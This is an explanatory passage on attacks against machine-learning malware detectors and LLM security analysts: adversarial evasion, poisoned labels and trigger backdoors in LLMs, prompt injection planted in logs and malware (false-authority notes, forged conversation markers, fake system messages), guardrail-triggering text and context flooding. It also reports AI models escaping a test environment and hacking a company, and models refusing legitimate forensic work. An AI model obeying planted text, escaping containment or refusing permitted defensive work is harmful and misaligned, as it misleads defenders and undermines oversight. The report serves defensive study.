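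The age of a detector also matters. Košťál and Jureček ran five evasion tools on two collections of Windows malware and kept the version of each file that a detector trained on 2018 data scored lowest. Of the files that this detector had originally caught, 98.35% in one collection and 92.20% in the other got past it. The tools had much less success against the EMBER2024 detector, and most of ten leading antivirus products resisted them well. Even before any changes, the older detector caught only 42.1% of the first collection, compared with 97.6% for EMBER2024. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered files still worked.

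Some detectors classify a program by what it does when it runs. Adding unused text to the file should not affect them, but an attacker can also alter the recorded behaviour. *Tarallo* (2025) reports that such attacks had success rates of up to 99% while the malware still performed its original functions.

Criminals may not need elaborate methods to fool a detector. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, researchers found 100 in which attackers had altered images to fool the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, and showed no sign of using the mathematical searches that dominate academic research.

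### Training against altered malware

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the defender alters malware, labels it correctly and adds it to the training data. McFadden and colleagues give the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

minimise over w: the average of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_w(x′), y) ]

In this formula, w is the model's adjustable settings, x is a training file and y is its correct label. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker could make, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part finds, for each file, the altered version that the model gets most wrong. The outer part adjusts the settings to reduce the average of these worst errors.

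After 15 rounds of this training, the seven detectors resisted most attacks, even from attackers who could see their scores. McFadden and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 9.9% of the malware, and an older one called APG on 16.3%. The training also lowered the detectors' average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing. APG produces less varied examples because it always picks the change that lowers the score most. When detectors were trained only against APG, the newer attack still succeeded on 62.4% of the malware.

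Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of changes the defender included. McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with half of the available code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3%.

A vendor may also lose much of this protection if it hardens its detector once and then retrains it in the usual way. When the researchers updated hardened detectors each month with new samples, the success rate of attacks prepared in advance rose from below 1% to about 20%. The rate stayed below 1% when each update also included freshly altered malware.

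### Poisoned labels and shared threat feeds

Retraining also gives attackers a chance to corrupt what the detector learns. Vendors need a steady supply of new files, and no team can examine millions of them by hand, so many labels come from other detectors. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and harmless if none flagged it in a new scan at least 30 days after it first appeared.

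Outsiders can't write these labels, but they can submit files to the services that supply the labels. NIST calls an attack clean-label poisoning if the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. If a malicious file fools the products that label it, it can enter the training data as an example of harmless software. Waiting before labelling reduces this risk. The 6,315 evasive files in EMBER2024 would have looked harmless on the first scan, but at least five products later flagged each one.

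Attackers have tried to poison real services. NIST cites an incident in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal to misclassify that family. Other attackers tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails, so that later malicious messages would get through.

Košťál and Jureček tested how much damage wrong labels can do by adding altered malware labelled as harmless to a detector's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the share of other altered malware that got past the detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%, while the detector's F1 score on the ordinary test files stayed at 0.996. Those test files contained no altered malware, so a vendor relying on them would not have noticed the problem. Adding the files with correct labels generally made the detector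 harder to fool.

The jump to 92.8% is close to a worst case because it depends on every added file receiving the wrong label, and these files had not fooled most of the leading antivirus products. The training data also had little variety. Even without poisoning, a detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the researchers' other collection.

### Poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the huge amount of public text that LLMs learn from dilutes what one attacker adds. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish.

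With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents contained about 420,000:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

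A security company that fine-tunes an LLM on past alerts therefore can't assume that a few hundred bad records will have no effect in a large dataset. The attacker could supply the trigger later, because many log entries contain text written by outsiders. But the experiments don't show that 250 documents could make an LLM call a particular kind of malware harmless, which is a subtler behaviour than producing gibberish and might take more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether behaviour planted during the initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The figure of 250 also doesn't apply to detectors such as EMBER2024's, which learn from labelled features rather than running text.

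Attackers can also poison the documents that an LLM looks up while it works, such as threat reports, old cases and a company's own notes. If a public threat feed accepts a false report that an attacker's server belongs to a software update service, an LLM that retrieves the report may dismiss connections to that server, even if it follows its instructions perfectly. Deleting the report corrects later answers without retraining, but it doesn't reopen the alerts that the LLM has already closed. If the SOC saves those closed cases for the LLM to consult, the LLM can repeat the error even after the report is deleted.

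## Text planted in logs and malware to change an AI's verdict

Attackers can plant text in logs and malware files more easily than in threat feeds, because they write part of the contents and defenders want an LLM to read these files. To poison a threat feed, an attacker has to get a false report into a source that defenders consult. In one laboratory experiment, notes that falsely claimed to come from security staff made an LLM label 68% of hostile log entries benign. Real malware also contains text addressed to AI analysts, but there is much less evidence that it works.

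### How evidence can steer a verdict

Suppose a SOC asks an LLM whether a logged web request is hostile. The model reads its instructions, the question and the attacker's words as one sequence of tokens, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. For the word that gives the verdict, this amounts to:

P(verdict | instructions, question, log entry, planted text)

The vertical bar means "given", and everything to the right of it, including the planted text, affects the probability. Suppose the model would give "malicious" a probability of 80% and "benign" 20% with the request alone, and the planted text changes these to 45% and 55%. At temperature 0 the model picks the more probable word, so the verdict becomes "benign" although the evidence of an attack is still there.

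Developers try to mark where the evidence starts and stops, for example by putting tags around each log field. Chat models also learn in training that certain markers begin the user's turn or the model's own reply. But because a model learns from examples how to respond to markers, nothing guarantees that it will ignore an imitation that an attacker has put inside a field. Software can delete exact copies of the real markers, but a model may respond to near copies in much the same way.

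Even an LLM that followed no instructions from a log could reach the wrong verdict by accepting a false statement in it. An analyst has to rely on some of the statements in the evidence. A note that a scan was part of an authorised test may be true, and a good human analyst would take it into account, but an attacker can write the same note.

### Four kinds of planted text in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang measured how well planted text works in logs. Their attacker is an outsider who expects an LLM to read the logs but doesn't know how the defender worded the prompt. For each task, they generated 200 log entries, 120 hostile and 80 harmless. The hostile entries covered six kinds of activity, including SQL injection, attempts to log in with stolen passwords, and scanning. They planted text in one randomly chosen field of each hostile entry, then gave the entries to GPT-4o-mini, a small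 OpenAI model from 2024.

The planted text was of four kinds. A direct command told the model to disregard its instructions and call the entry benign. A false-authority note was written as if by the SOC's own staff, such as an administrator who had approved the entry. Forged structure imitated the layout of the prompt, for example with a marker that seemed to end the log, followed by a finished verdict. A disguised command was labelled as encoded data but written in plain English, so it did not test whether a model would decode a hidden instruction and follow it.

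The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The undefended prompt gave the model its role and listed the log fields. The simplest defence put tags around each field and added a statement that the contents were untrusted data. A second used the same tags and also replaced phrases that looked like planted instructions before the entry reached the model. The third used the tags but left the phrases in, and restricted the answer to a fixed set, such as three labels or three ready-written recommendations.

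That made 48 combinations of text, task and defence. The disguised command failed in all 12 of its combinations. For the other three kinds of text, these are the shares of the 120 hostile entries on which the attack worked:

| Task and planted text | No special defence | Fields tagged as data | Tags, suspicious phrases replaced | Tags, fixed set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
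| Classification: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification: forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary: direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation: direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation: forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

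Direct commands never changed a classification. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because developers train models to resist that well-known wording. A SOC that tested its LLM only with direct commands could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

All 48 combinations included planted text, so there is no direct comparison with untouched log entries. But when the text was a direct or disguised command, the model never called a hostile entry benign. It could evidently recognise these entries as hostile, so the 68% must be largely due to the wording of the false notes. This comparison is imperfect, because an obvious command may itself make an entry look suspicious.

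It is harder to tell which part of the wording mattered, because Pandey and Bhujang's example of false authority contains both a claim that someone has approved the entry and a request for a benign label. A version with only the claim would show whether the model was following an instruction or accepting a false claim. Telling a model to ignore instructions in the data should help more against instructions than against false claims.

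### Why summaries were easier to manipulate

Forged structure worked on only 17% of undefended classifications but 96% of undefended summaries. Planted text can affect a summary in more ways because the model has to decide which details to include and how to express doubt, rather than just choose one label. In one case, the model described a log entry containing an obvious SQL injection attempt as routine application traffic.

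A misleading summary can be hard to catch automatically. Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit benign labels among the undefended summaries with forged structure. The attacks succeeded because the summaries omitted the intrusion, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. The researchers warn that a monitor looking only for benign labels would miss nearly all of these attacks. But the one misleading summary they print describes the entry as "classified as benign", so it is unclear exactly how they counted explicit labels.

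Recommendations were harder to manipulate, but a wrong one could do more direct harm. Even when the model's answers were limited to three prewritten sentences, planted text claiming false authority succeeded on 20% of the hostile entries. In those 24 cases, the model advised the defender to do nothing about a real attack.

### How much the defences helped

Averaged over all four kinds of text and all three tasks, the attack success rate was 26.6% with no special defence and 17.3% with tagged fields. It fell to 13.2% when software also replaced suspicious phrases, and to 11.8% when the defence used tags and a fixed set of answers. Pandey and Bhujang call this last defence the strongest.

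Averages like these make the risk look smaller than it would be against a competent attacker, who has no reason to use the disguised command that always fails. If the attacker picks the most effective text for each task, the average with no special defence is:

(68% + 96% + 39%) ÷ 3 = 67.7%

With a fixed set of answers it is:

(33% + 38% + 20%) ÷ 3 = 30.3%

The same calculation for the defence that replaces suspicious phrases gives 26.0%, slightly better on this measure than the supposedly strongest defence. The gap is too small to show which is better, because the main rates have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points. Against either defence, a determined attacker would succeed at roughly two to two and a half times the published average rates.

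Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers may have made one attack more effective. False authority changed 15% of classifications when the prompt only tagged the fields, but 33% when the defence also restricted the answers. Restricting the output can't undo the effect of a false note the model has already read. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the note pushed more decisions towards "benign" because the model had fewer answers to choose from, but they did not test this. Their tables cover only the hostile entries, so they don't show whether any defence caused more false alarms on the 80 harmless ones.

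The rates may not carry over to another SOC. The researchers generated the logs from templates, whereas real logs contain shortened and reformatted fields that could spoil planted text or, occasionally, help it. GPT-4o-mini is also more than two years old, and such results can go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple program to imitate an LLM analyst, using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct commands would work on 92% of undefended classifications, but the real model's rate was 0%. Its prediction for forged structure in undefended summaries was close, at 95% compared with a real rate of 96%.

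The experiment also does not show how the answers vary, because Pandey and Bhujang set the temperature to 0 and did not measure repeated runs. The 68% is the share of entries on which the false notes worked. An attacker does not necessarily have a 68% chance with any particular entry, or when resending a request that failed, because some entries might fool the model every time and others never.

### Planted text in real malware

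Text in malware can reach an LLM in a similar way. Analysis software extracts readable text or code from a suspicious file and sends it to the model with a question. A malware author can include a message intended for the model in that file. The message doesn't have to do anything when the malware runs, so adding it takes almost no effort.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 malware samples that contain such messages. Cisco Talos collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026, and they belong to four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. FRUITSHELL, the earliest, is a reverse shell, a program that connects an infected computer to the attacker and runs the commands it receives. A comment at the top tells any AI that the file needs no analysis because it only calculates prime numbers, though the script contains no code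 for doing so. Google found criminals using FRUITSHELL in real attacks, and *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack* (Expert Insights) reports that Google described it as publicly available.

In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts, none of them a version of FRUITSHELL. The scripts came from at least four actors and ranged from simple programs to ROZESHELL, an advanced collection of scripts.

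This copying shows that the idea has spread, but it is weak evidence that the comment works. An attacker who adds two lines to a script loses nothing if no AI ever reads them. Outsiders also can't usually see the verdict a company's AI gives, so an attacker may keep using a comment that has never fooled one.

Some of the malware is dangerous even without the messages. *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter (Cadieux, 2026), reports that MANTLEMAZE exploits flawed drivers (software that lets an operating system control hardware) to disable EDR products from the core of the system. The newsletter also describes a more advanced method called "template spraying", meant to trick specific LLMs. The name suggests that the attacker includes imitations of the conversation markers that different models use, hoping that one will match the defender's model.

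A malware sample from June 2025, uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal from the Netherlands, looks like an experiment. Strings in the file suggest that its author called it Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a half-finished program that collected information about a computer but printed some of it on the screen instead of sending it to an attacker. The program also contained a command for an AI to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. Check Point could only guess why the author had included the command.

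SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, found a much more elaborate attempt in a Mac backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links the backdoor with high confidence to a group of hacking operations aligned with North Korea. The backdoor can steal browser data, terminal histories and a copy of the file where a Mac stores passwords. It also contains 38 fake system messages, formatted to imitate the layout an AI analysis tool might use around its data. The messages report faults such as expired credentials, a lack of memory and a full disk, and are meant to make an AI agent abandon the analysis or refuse to do it.

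Skynet's author wrote one command, while the makers of Gaslight tried to make the model's whole working environment look broken. In the log experiment's terms, attackers have moved from direct commands towards forged structure, the kind of text that worked best against undefended summaries. There are too few cases to call this a general trend, and the four actors who copied FRUITSHELL's comment did not refine it.

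### Malicious software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages published by strangers. Some defenders use an LLM to check a package before anyone installs it. The model may read the source code, comments and documentation, so an attacker could use any of these to plant a note declaring the code safe. Programmers often leave notes about what code does and how they tested it, so a false one may not look out of place.

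SentinelLABS mentions two examples of planted text in supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they get from others. In one, called Hades, a data-stealing program began with a fake prompt-injection header meant to confuse AI analysis. In the other, the leaked code of the Shai-Hulud malware contained a string intended to stop Claude Code from examining it. Mascellino (2026), in *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, mentions another case involving npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, in which malware tried to manipulate AI detection.

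A false "safe" verdict on a package could do more damage than one on a log entry, because one package can end up in many companies' software. SentinelLABS describes what the text in Hades and Shai-Hulud was for, but doesn't report how often it worked.

### Intent and effect

A message to an AI inside a malware file is strong evidence that the file's author wanted to influence an AI, or was at least experimenting with the idea. To show that the message has an effect, a tester has to run the file through the same system with and without the message. If the system's answers vary for the same input, the tester has to run each version more than once.

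Check Point ran the Skynet sample through its own analysis system, which connects an LLM to tools for examining programs. The command planted in the sample failed against two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Check Point's shorter account, *AI Evasion*, adds that the model correctly classified the file as malicious and that its output mentioned the attempted prompt injection. Check Point called the command poorly written, so its failure doesn't show that these models would resist a better one.

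SentinelLABS describes the apparent purpose of Gaslight's 38 messages but doesn't report testing them on a model. Static scanners on VirusTotal, which inspect a file without running it, still missed the program a month after someone uploaded it. This isn't evidence that the messages worked, because conventional scanners don't follow written instructions and must have missed the file for another reason.

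Secondary reports can present what malware was designed to do as something it has done. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, states that the malware causes AI agents to misinterpret or abandon their analysis. SentinelLABS, which found the malware, reported only that its makers had designed it to do this.

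Talos has the best figure for how well planted text works in real malware. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The Talos newsletter published the same day gives 35% for the techniques in general, without mentioning that this was the rate for the best ones, so its readers would expect a typical planted message to work more often than the tests suggest.

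The same overall success rate can also come from very different results. Suppose a tester tries one message repeatedly on 20 models. If it always fools seven of them and never fools the other 13, it succeeds in 35% of runs, and an attacker facing one of the 13 gains nothing by trying again. If it fools every model about a third of the time, the overall rate is much the same, but any of the 20 might give a different verdict on the next attempt. In either case, working out how much of the rate is due to the planted text also requires knowing how often the models misjudge the same malware without it.

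Little evidence so far suggests that such malware has reached many victims. The 12 AI-related samples that McBroom traced to customers' computers came from five malware families, and the descriptions of those families mention no text addressed to an AI. But the records of those computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so they end just as Check Point found Skynet and almost a year before Gaslight appeared on VirusTotal.

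### Text hidden in compiled programs

FRUITSHELL is a script, so anyone who opens the file can read the comment. Much other malware is compiled into machine instructions, which are very hard for people to read, so analysts use a decompiler to turn them back into approximate source code. In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Crawford and McClure (2026) tested whether text planted in a program could survive decompilation and make an AI agent describe the program wrongly.

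The agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency. The planted text combined imitation conversation markers, the decompiled code of a different program, and instructions to trust this code instead of Ghidra's real output. If the attack worked, the agent described the wrong program. In one example, the planted code came from a program that adds up the digits of a number.

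A genetic algorithm chose the wording. It started with a set of different texts, kept those that worked best, and combined and altered them to produce the next set. It scored each text by how likely the model was to write the false description:

score(a) = log P(t₁ | c, a) + log P(t₂ | c, a, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | c, a, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here a is the planted text, c is everything else in the prompt, and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the false description. Each term measures how likely the model is to write the next token of that description, given the tokens before it. The search therefore improves the text before any version succeeds, just as an attacker who sees a malware detector's score learns more than one who sees only the verdict.

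Crawford and McClure made 20 programs in this way, and all 20 fooled Qwen3-8B, the model on which the algorithm had tuned the text. Thirteen also fooled OSS-120B, a much larger model. To score the texts, an attacker needs to see the model's probabilities, which is easy with a downloaded model but often impossible with a commercial one. The result for OSS-120B suggests an attacker could tune the text on one model and use it against another, as attackers can with malware detectors.

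These tests show an effect on an AI agent, which most reports on real malware do not. But the programs were short, harmless exercises for people learning to code, and the agent had to describe them, not decide whether they were malicious. Real malware is usually larger, with many functions that could reveal its purpose. Fake code for one function might not hide what the others do. Crawford and McClure call for tests on more complicated programs.

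### Searching for planted text

Planted text can also give an attacker away. A model can only respond to words it can read, and Fetterman argues that defenders can therefore always detect them. Few ordinary programs contain a message telling an AI malware analyst to stop. Cadieux advises security teams to treat such messages as a sign that a file is suspicious, and Fetterman's CAIRN toolkit already searches for them. Skynet's command failed in Check Point's test because the model detected and reported it.

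This argument works well for copied text such as FRUITSHELL's comment, which a simple search can find, but less well when an attacker changes the wording. Crawford and McClure first searched for text in angle brackets, which enclosed the conversation markers in their attacks. When they changed the markers to square brackets, the search found none of the 20 programs. The change also made the attacks less effective, but 8 of the 20 still fooled Qwen3-8B and 10 fooled OSS-120B.

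They then trained a neural network to recognise planted text. Given a list of the readable strings in each file, it flagged all 20 programs with either kind of bracket. Given the decompiled code, it flagged only 15 of 24 functions with angle brackets and 17 of 24 with square ones. In a separate test that also included harmless examples, it caught every attack, and five out of six of its alarms were correct. Judging by the published scores, this test included only about 41 pieces of text, five of them attacks, so its results are a rough guide at best.

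The list of strings was also easy to avoid. Crawford and McClure stored the planted text so that it was missing from the list but still appeared in the decompiled code. The text then reached the agent but not the neural network. With this change, the attack succeeded on 18 of the 20 programs. A scanner can therefore miss text that an AI analyst can read, because the two may be using different representations of the same file.

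A defender can respond by scanning the decompiled code as well, so the researchers designed an adaptive attack, one that takes account of the defence it faces. They changed the genetic algorithm to reward text that both misled the agent and looked harmless to the neural network. In simplified form, it maximised:

log(1 − P(flagged as planted text)) + λ × log P(false description)

The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to misleading the agent compared with avoiding detection. Even when the neural network checked the decompiled code, the search found text that did both for 13 of the 20 programs. An attacker would need the detector's scores to copy this method exactly, so a company can make the attack harder by keeping them private. But a detector that does well against existing planted text may do much worse once attackers work around it.

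Searching logs for planted text is also difficult because a false note can look like a real one. A message telling an AI to ignore its instructions has no obvious place in a web request, but a claim that the security team has approved a scan might be genuine. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, replacing suspicious phrases cut the success rate of forged structure in summaries from 75% to 27%. The success rate of false authority fell only from 44% to 35%, a difference close to the margin of error.

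A stricter search would catch more of these notes, but it would also flag harmless material, such as programs that use AI and contain instructions for a model, or security reports that quote attack text. A match is therefore better treated as one piece of evidence about a file than as a verdict on it.

The order of the checks also matters, because a separate program that searches the file for planted text first can raise an alarm whatever the LLM later concludes. If the defender instead relies on the LLM to notice planted text while it analyses the file, as happened with Skynet, a better-written message could both change the verdict and keep the warning out of the report.

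## Making an AI analyst refuse or run out of room

Planted text can also help an attacker by stopping the LLM from giving a verdict or by limiting the verdict to part of the file. This is an attack on availability, because it keeps a system from doing its job instead of making it give a wrong answer. In 2026, researchers found malware that tried this in two ways. Some of it contained text on a forbidden subject, so that a guardrail would end the analysis. One package contained so much filler that the model might have no room left for the hostile code. How much either method helps an attacker depends on what the defender's software does when the LLM refuses or runs out of room.

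### Text that triggers a guardrail

In late August 2026, the Slovak security company ESET reported that hackers had written a request for help building a nuclear weapon into a comment in a malicious script. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), a fuller account from September, explains that the hackers wanted an LLM-powered scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the hostile code.

The hackers belong to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy organisations. They used the script against a target in Ukraine to install MATCHBOIL, a program that fetches further malware and that only this group uses. According to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), UAC-0099 has passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

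The comment suggests that UAC-0099 expected an AI to read its script. ESET adds that in other recent attacks the group checked whether analysis tools such as Wireshark were running. But BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that nobody has publicly named an AI model or security product that GuardBreaker defeated.

Other attackers had already tried the same trick. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes Python packages from June that contained fake instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. The packages were part of several linked campaigns, including Hades. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that in some of the text, the attackers also told the AI it was running in an unrestricted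 mode. This is a common jailbreak technique, but here the attacker benefits if the guardrail detects and blocks it.

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software company JFrog, gave several models a file from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. The file began with text that resembled classified documents about weapons. Cohen ran the test through chatbots, programming interfaces (APIs), a coding agent and a program for running models locally. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every mode. Gemini's blocked it over the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model all read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the disguised code.

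Cohen attributes the blocked answers to separate filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out. In some cases the model had already begun to describe the suspicious code when a refusal replaced its answer, so a model better at recognising malware would not have helped.

Cohen tested only one file and does not say how many times each model read it. Cohen also reports no run with the planted text removed, so the hostile code itself may have caused some of the blocks, since some guardrails restrict work on malware. Providers adjust their guardrails, so the results may no longer hold.

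Cohen and Fetterman both advise developers to make the model treat everything in a file as evidence, never as instructions. This could stop the model from answering the fake request, but a separate filter may still react to the forbidden subject. Cohen notes that a filter that checks the whole file will find the text wherever it is. If the text is at the top, an agent that reads the file in order will also stop before it reaches any code.

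### Filling the context window

The context window is the amount of text a model can read at once, measured in tokens. It has to hold the defender's instructions and the file, and usually the answer too:

instructions + file + answer ≤ context window

ESET describes a package on npm, the JavaScript registry, whose main file repeated a three-word phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times. The malicious script came after the repetitions. Suppose the phrase takes up five tokens and appears 40,000 times:

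5 × 40,000 = 200,000 tokens

A model with a context window of 200,000 tokens would have no room left for the malicious script. A model with a window of a million tokens could read the whole file, but the defender would have to pay to process the filler, and LLMs sometimes overlook details in very long inputs.

If a file is too long, the scanner may return an error and give no verdict, or it may cut off the end of the file. In the second case, the model receives only the repeated phrase at the start and may correctly classify that part as harmless. This can be worse than a refusal, because a "benign" verdict on the first part of a file looks the same as a verdict on all of it. A scanner can distinguish the two by recording how much of the file the model received and marking any partial verdict as incomplete.

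Splitting the file into pieces lets the model read everything, but the software then has to combine the answers. If nine pieces contain filler and the tenth contains malware, a majority vote would pass the file. The software could instead flag any file with at least one piece labelled malicious, but long harmless files would cause more false alarms, since each piece is another chance for a mistake. Malware spread across several pieces might also look harmless in each of them.

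An ordinary program can easily find and remove tens of thousands of identical phrases, but an attacker could make the filler harder to spot by using varied, harmless code. ESET warns that oddly structured files could also lead a scanner to read only part of their contents, and that attackers could disguise malicious code as confidential data.

Socket, a company that checks software packages for malware, reported that the npm package combined four techniques: flooding, prompt injection, comments meant to trigger guardrails, and disguised code. If a scanner failed on this package, that alone wouldn't show which technique was responsible. ESET describes the flooding as an attempt to exhaust the context window but gives no example of the flooding stopping a scanner.

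### What happens to a refused file

Suppose a company uses an LLM to check every new software package before its programmers can install it. One package contains malware and a paragraph about nuclear weapons, and the LLM replies that it can't help.

In the simplest design, the company's software searches the reply for the word "malicious" and blocks the package if the word appears. A refusal doesn't contain the word, so the package goes through. Cohen warns about scanners that treat "no answer" as "nothing found". The programmer may have left out a rule for refusals by oversight. The mistake can do damage immediately, because the hostile code in the Shai-Hulud sample runs as soon as someone installs the package.

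A more careful design asks again. If the model refuses this file 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses three times in a row is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

If a filter blocks the file every time, retrying achieves nothing. Even when retrying can help, the software needs a rule for what to do if the last attempt fails. If that rule is to approve the package, the retries only delay the attack slightly.

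The software could also send the file to a different model. Cohen's results suggest this can work, since several models read the file that Claude's guardrail had blocked. VOLTA, the data-stealing malware, already handles refusals this way for its developer. But if the second model is worse at recognising malware, an attacker can trigger a refusal to get the file checked by the weaker model. The company therefore needs to test the second model as thoroughly as the first, including on files with planted text.

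The third design holds the package and sends it to a person. The malware can't run while it waits, so this is much safer than approving it, but people take time. If each review takes ten minutes, an attacker who submits 60 packages that trigger refusals creates this much work for one analyst:

60 × 10 minutes = 10 hours

The attacker can hide one important package among the 60, or use the queue to keep the analyst away from an intrusion elsewhere. Programmers waiting for legitimate packages may also press the company to release them without a full review.

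Delay is more dangerous when the LLM is investigating an intruder already inside the network, because a held file can't run but an intruder can keep working while the investigation is stalled. Cisco Talos warns that passing refusals to a person may give an attacker time to finish. In some of the Artex intrusions, attackers gained privileged access in less than three hours, so a ten-hour queue could be too slow. ESET also warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that require human approval and exploit the wait.

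Checks that don't use an LLM can shorten the queue. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes Socket's assessment that pattern matching and behavioural rules still work on files with forbidden text. Such rules could find several suspicious features in Cohen's sample. For example, it claimed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run code, but it ran code when installed. A company could block packages like this automatically and leave the less obvious cases to its analysts.

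Refusals can also make a scanner look better than it is. Suppose it receives 100 malicious files, refuses 20 and correctly identifies 76 of the other 80. It has judged 95% of those 80 files correctly but detected only 76% of the malware. A SOC should therefore count refusals and incomplete readings separately from correct and incorrect verdicts. Even so, a low refusal rate on everyday files is weak evidence of how the scanner will handle files written to cause refusals.

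### Who should control the guardrails

Refusals can hinder defenders even when no attacker has planned them. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that security teams should control the guardrails on their own AI, because providers' restrictions can block legitimate work such as decoding malware or explaining an exploit. Talos calls the time lost to these refusals a "safety penalty". It tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes led to blocked answers.

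Talos's main example is a July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped a test environment and hacked the company. Talos mentions only an unreleased model. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its main cloud LLM, but the model refused the forensic request. Switching to GLM-5.2, a model the company could run itself, delayed the response.

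This shows that a refusal can delay a real investigation, though Talos doesn't say how long the delay lasted or whether it allowed further damage. Hugging Face's staff work with downloadable models every day, so most other security teams would find it much harder to switch to one during an emergency.

Talos suggests four ways to prepare. A company can run a model on its own hardware, but this requires scarce chips and specialist staff. It can rent machines and choose the model, although dedicated capacity is often scarce and shared services may reintroduce the provider's guardrails. It can keep a cloud model for most tasks and automatically send refused requests to a model it controls, which means maintaining two systems and keeping their answers consistent. Talos's most speculative idea is for companies in one industry to share a model, but an attack on the whole industry could overload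 it when they all needed it.

Providers restrict cyber requests because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. An explanation of how an exploit works can help a defender fix a flaw or an attacker use it. Providers also cannot safely accept every claim to be doing defensive work, because attackers make such claims too. Rafe Pilling of Sophos told Help Net Security that in a number of cases over the past year, including attacks on government entities in Mexico, people had got around models' safeguards by giving harmless-sounding explanations such as authorised testing.

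Some providers therefore check who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme offers verified security workers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests. Anthropic blocks high-risk requests by default but lets defenders apply for an exemption through its Cyber Verification Program. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic also lets a vetted group of infrastructure partners use its Claude Mythos model to find and patch flaws in code, according to Futurium's *Weaponized at Birth*.

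Talos replies that attackers can avoid these restrictions by choosing a downloadable model that refuses less, or by removing the safety training from one. Its prompt logs also show attackers getting past commercial guardrails by claiming, without proof, to have permission. This evidence suggests that the restrictions often fail to stop attackers, but also that providers have good reason to verify identities. The logs are less useful for judging how many attacks guardrails prevent, because someone who gives up after a refusal may leave nothing worth finding.

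Verified access would help in a case like Hugging Face's, where the forensic request itself caused the refusal. It may not help against GuardBreaker, because the attacker writes the file and can include a request about nuclear weapons, which a provider's permission for a verified analyst to discuss exploits doesn't necessarily cover. A model under the defender's control could avoid that refusal, but an attacker could still fill its context window or plant instructions to report the file as benign.

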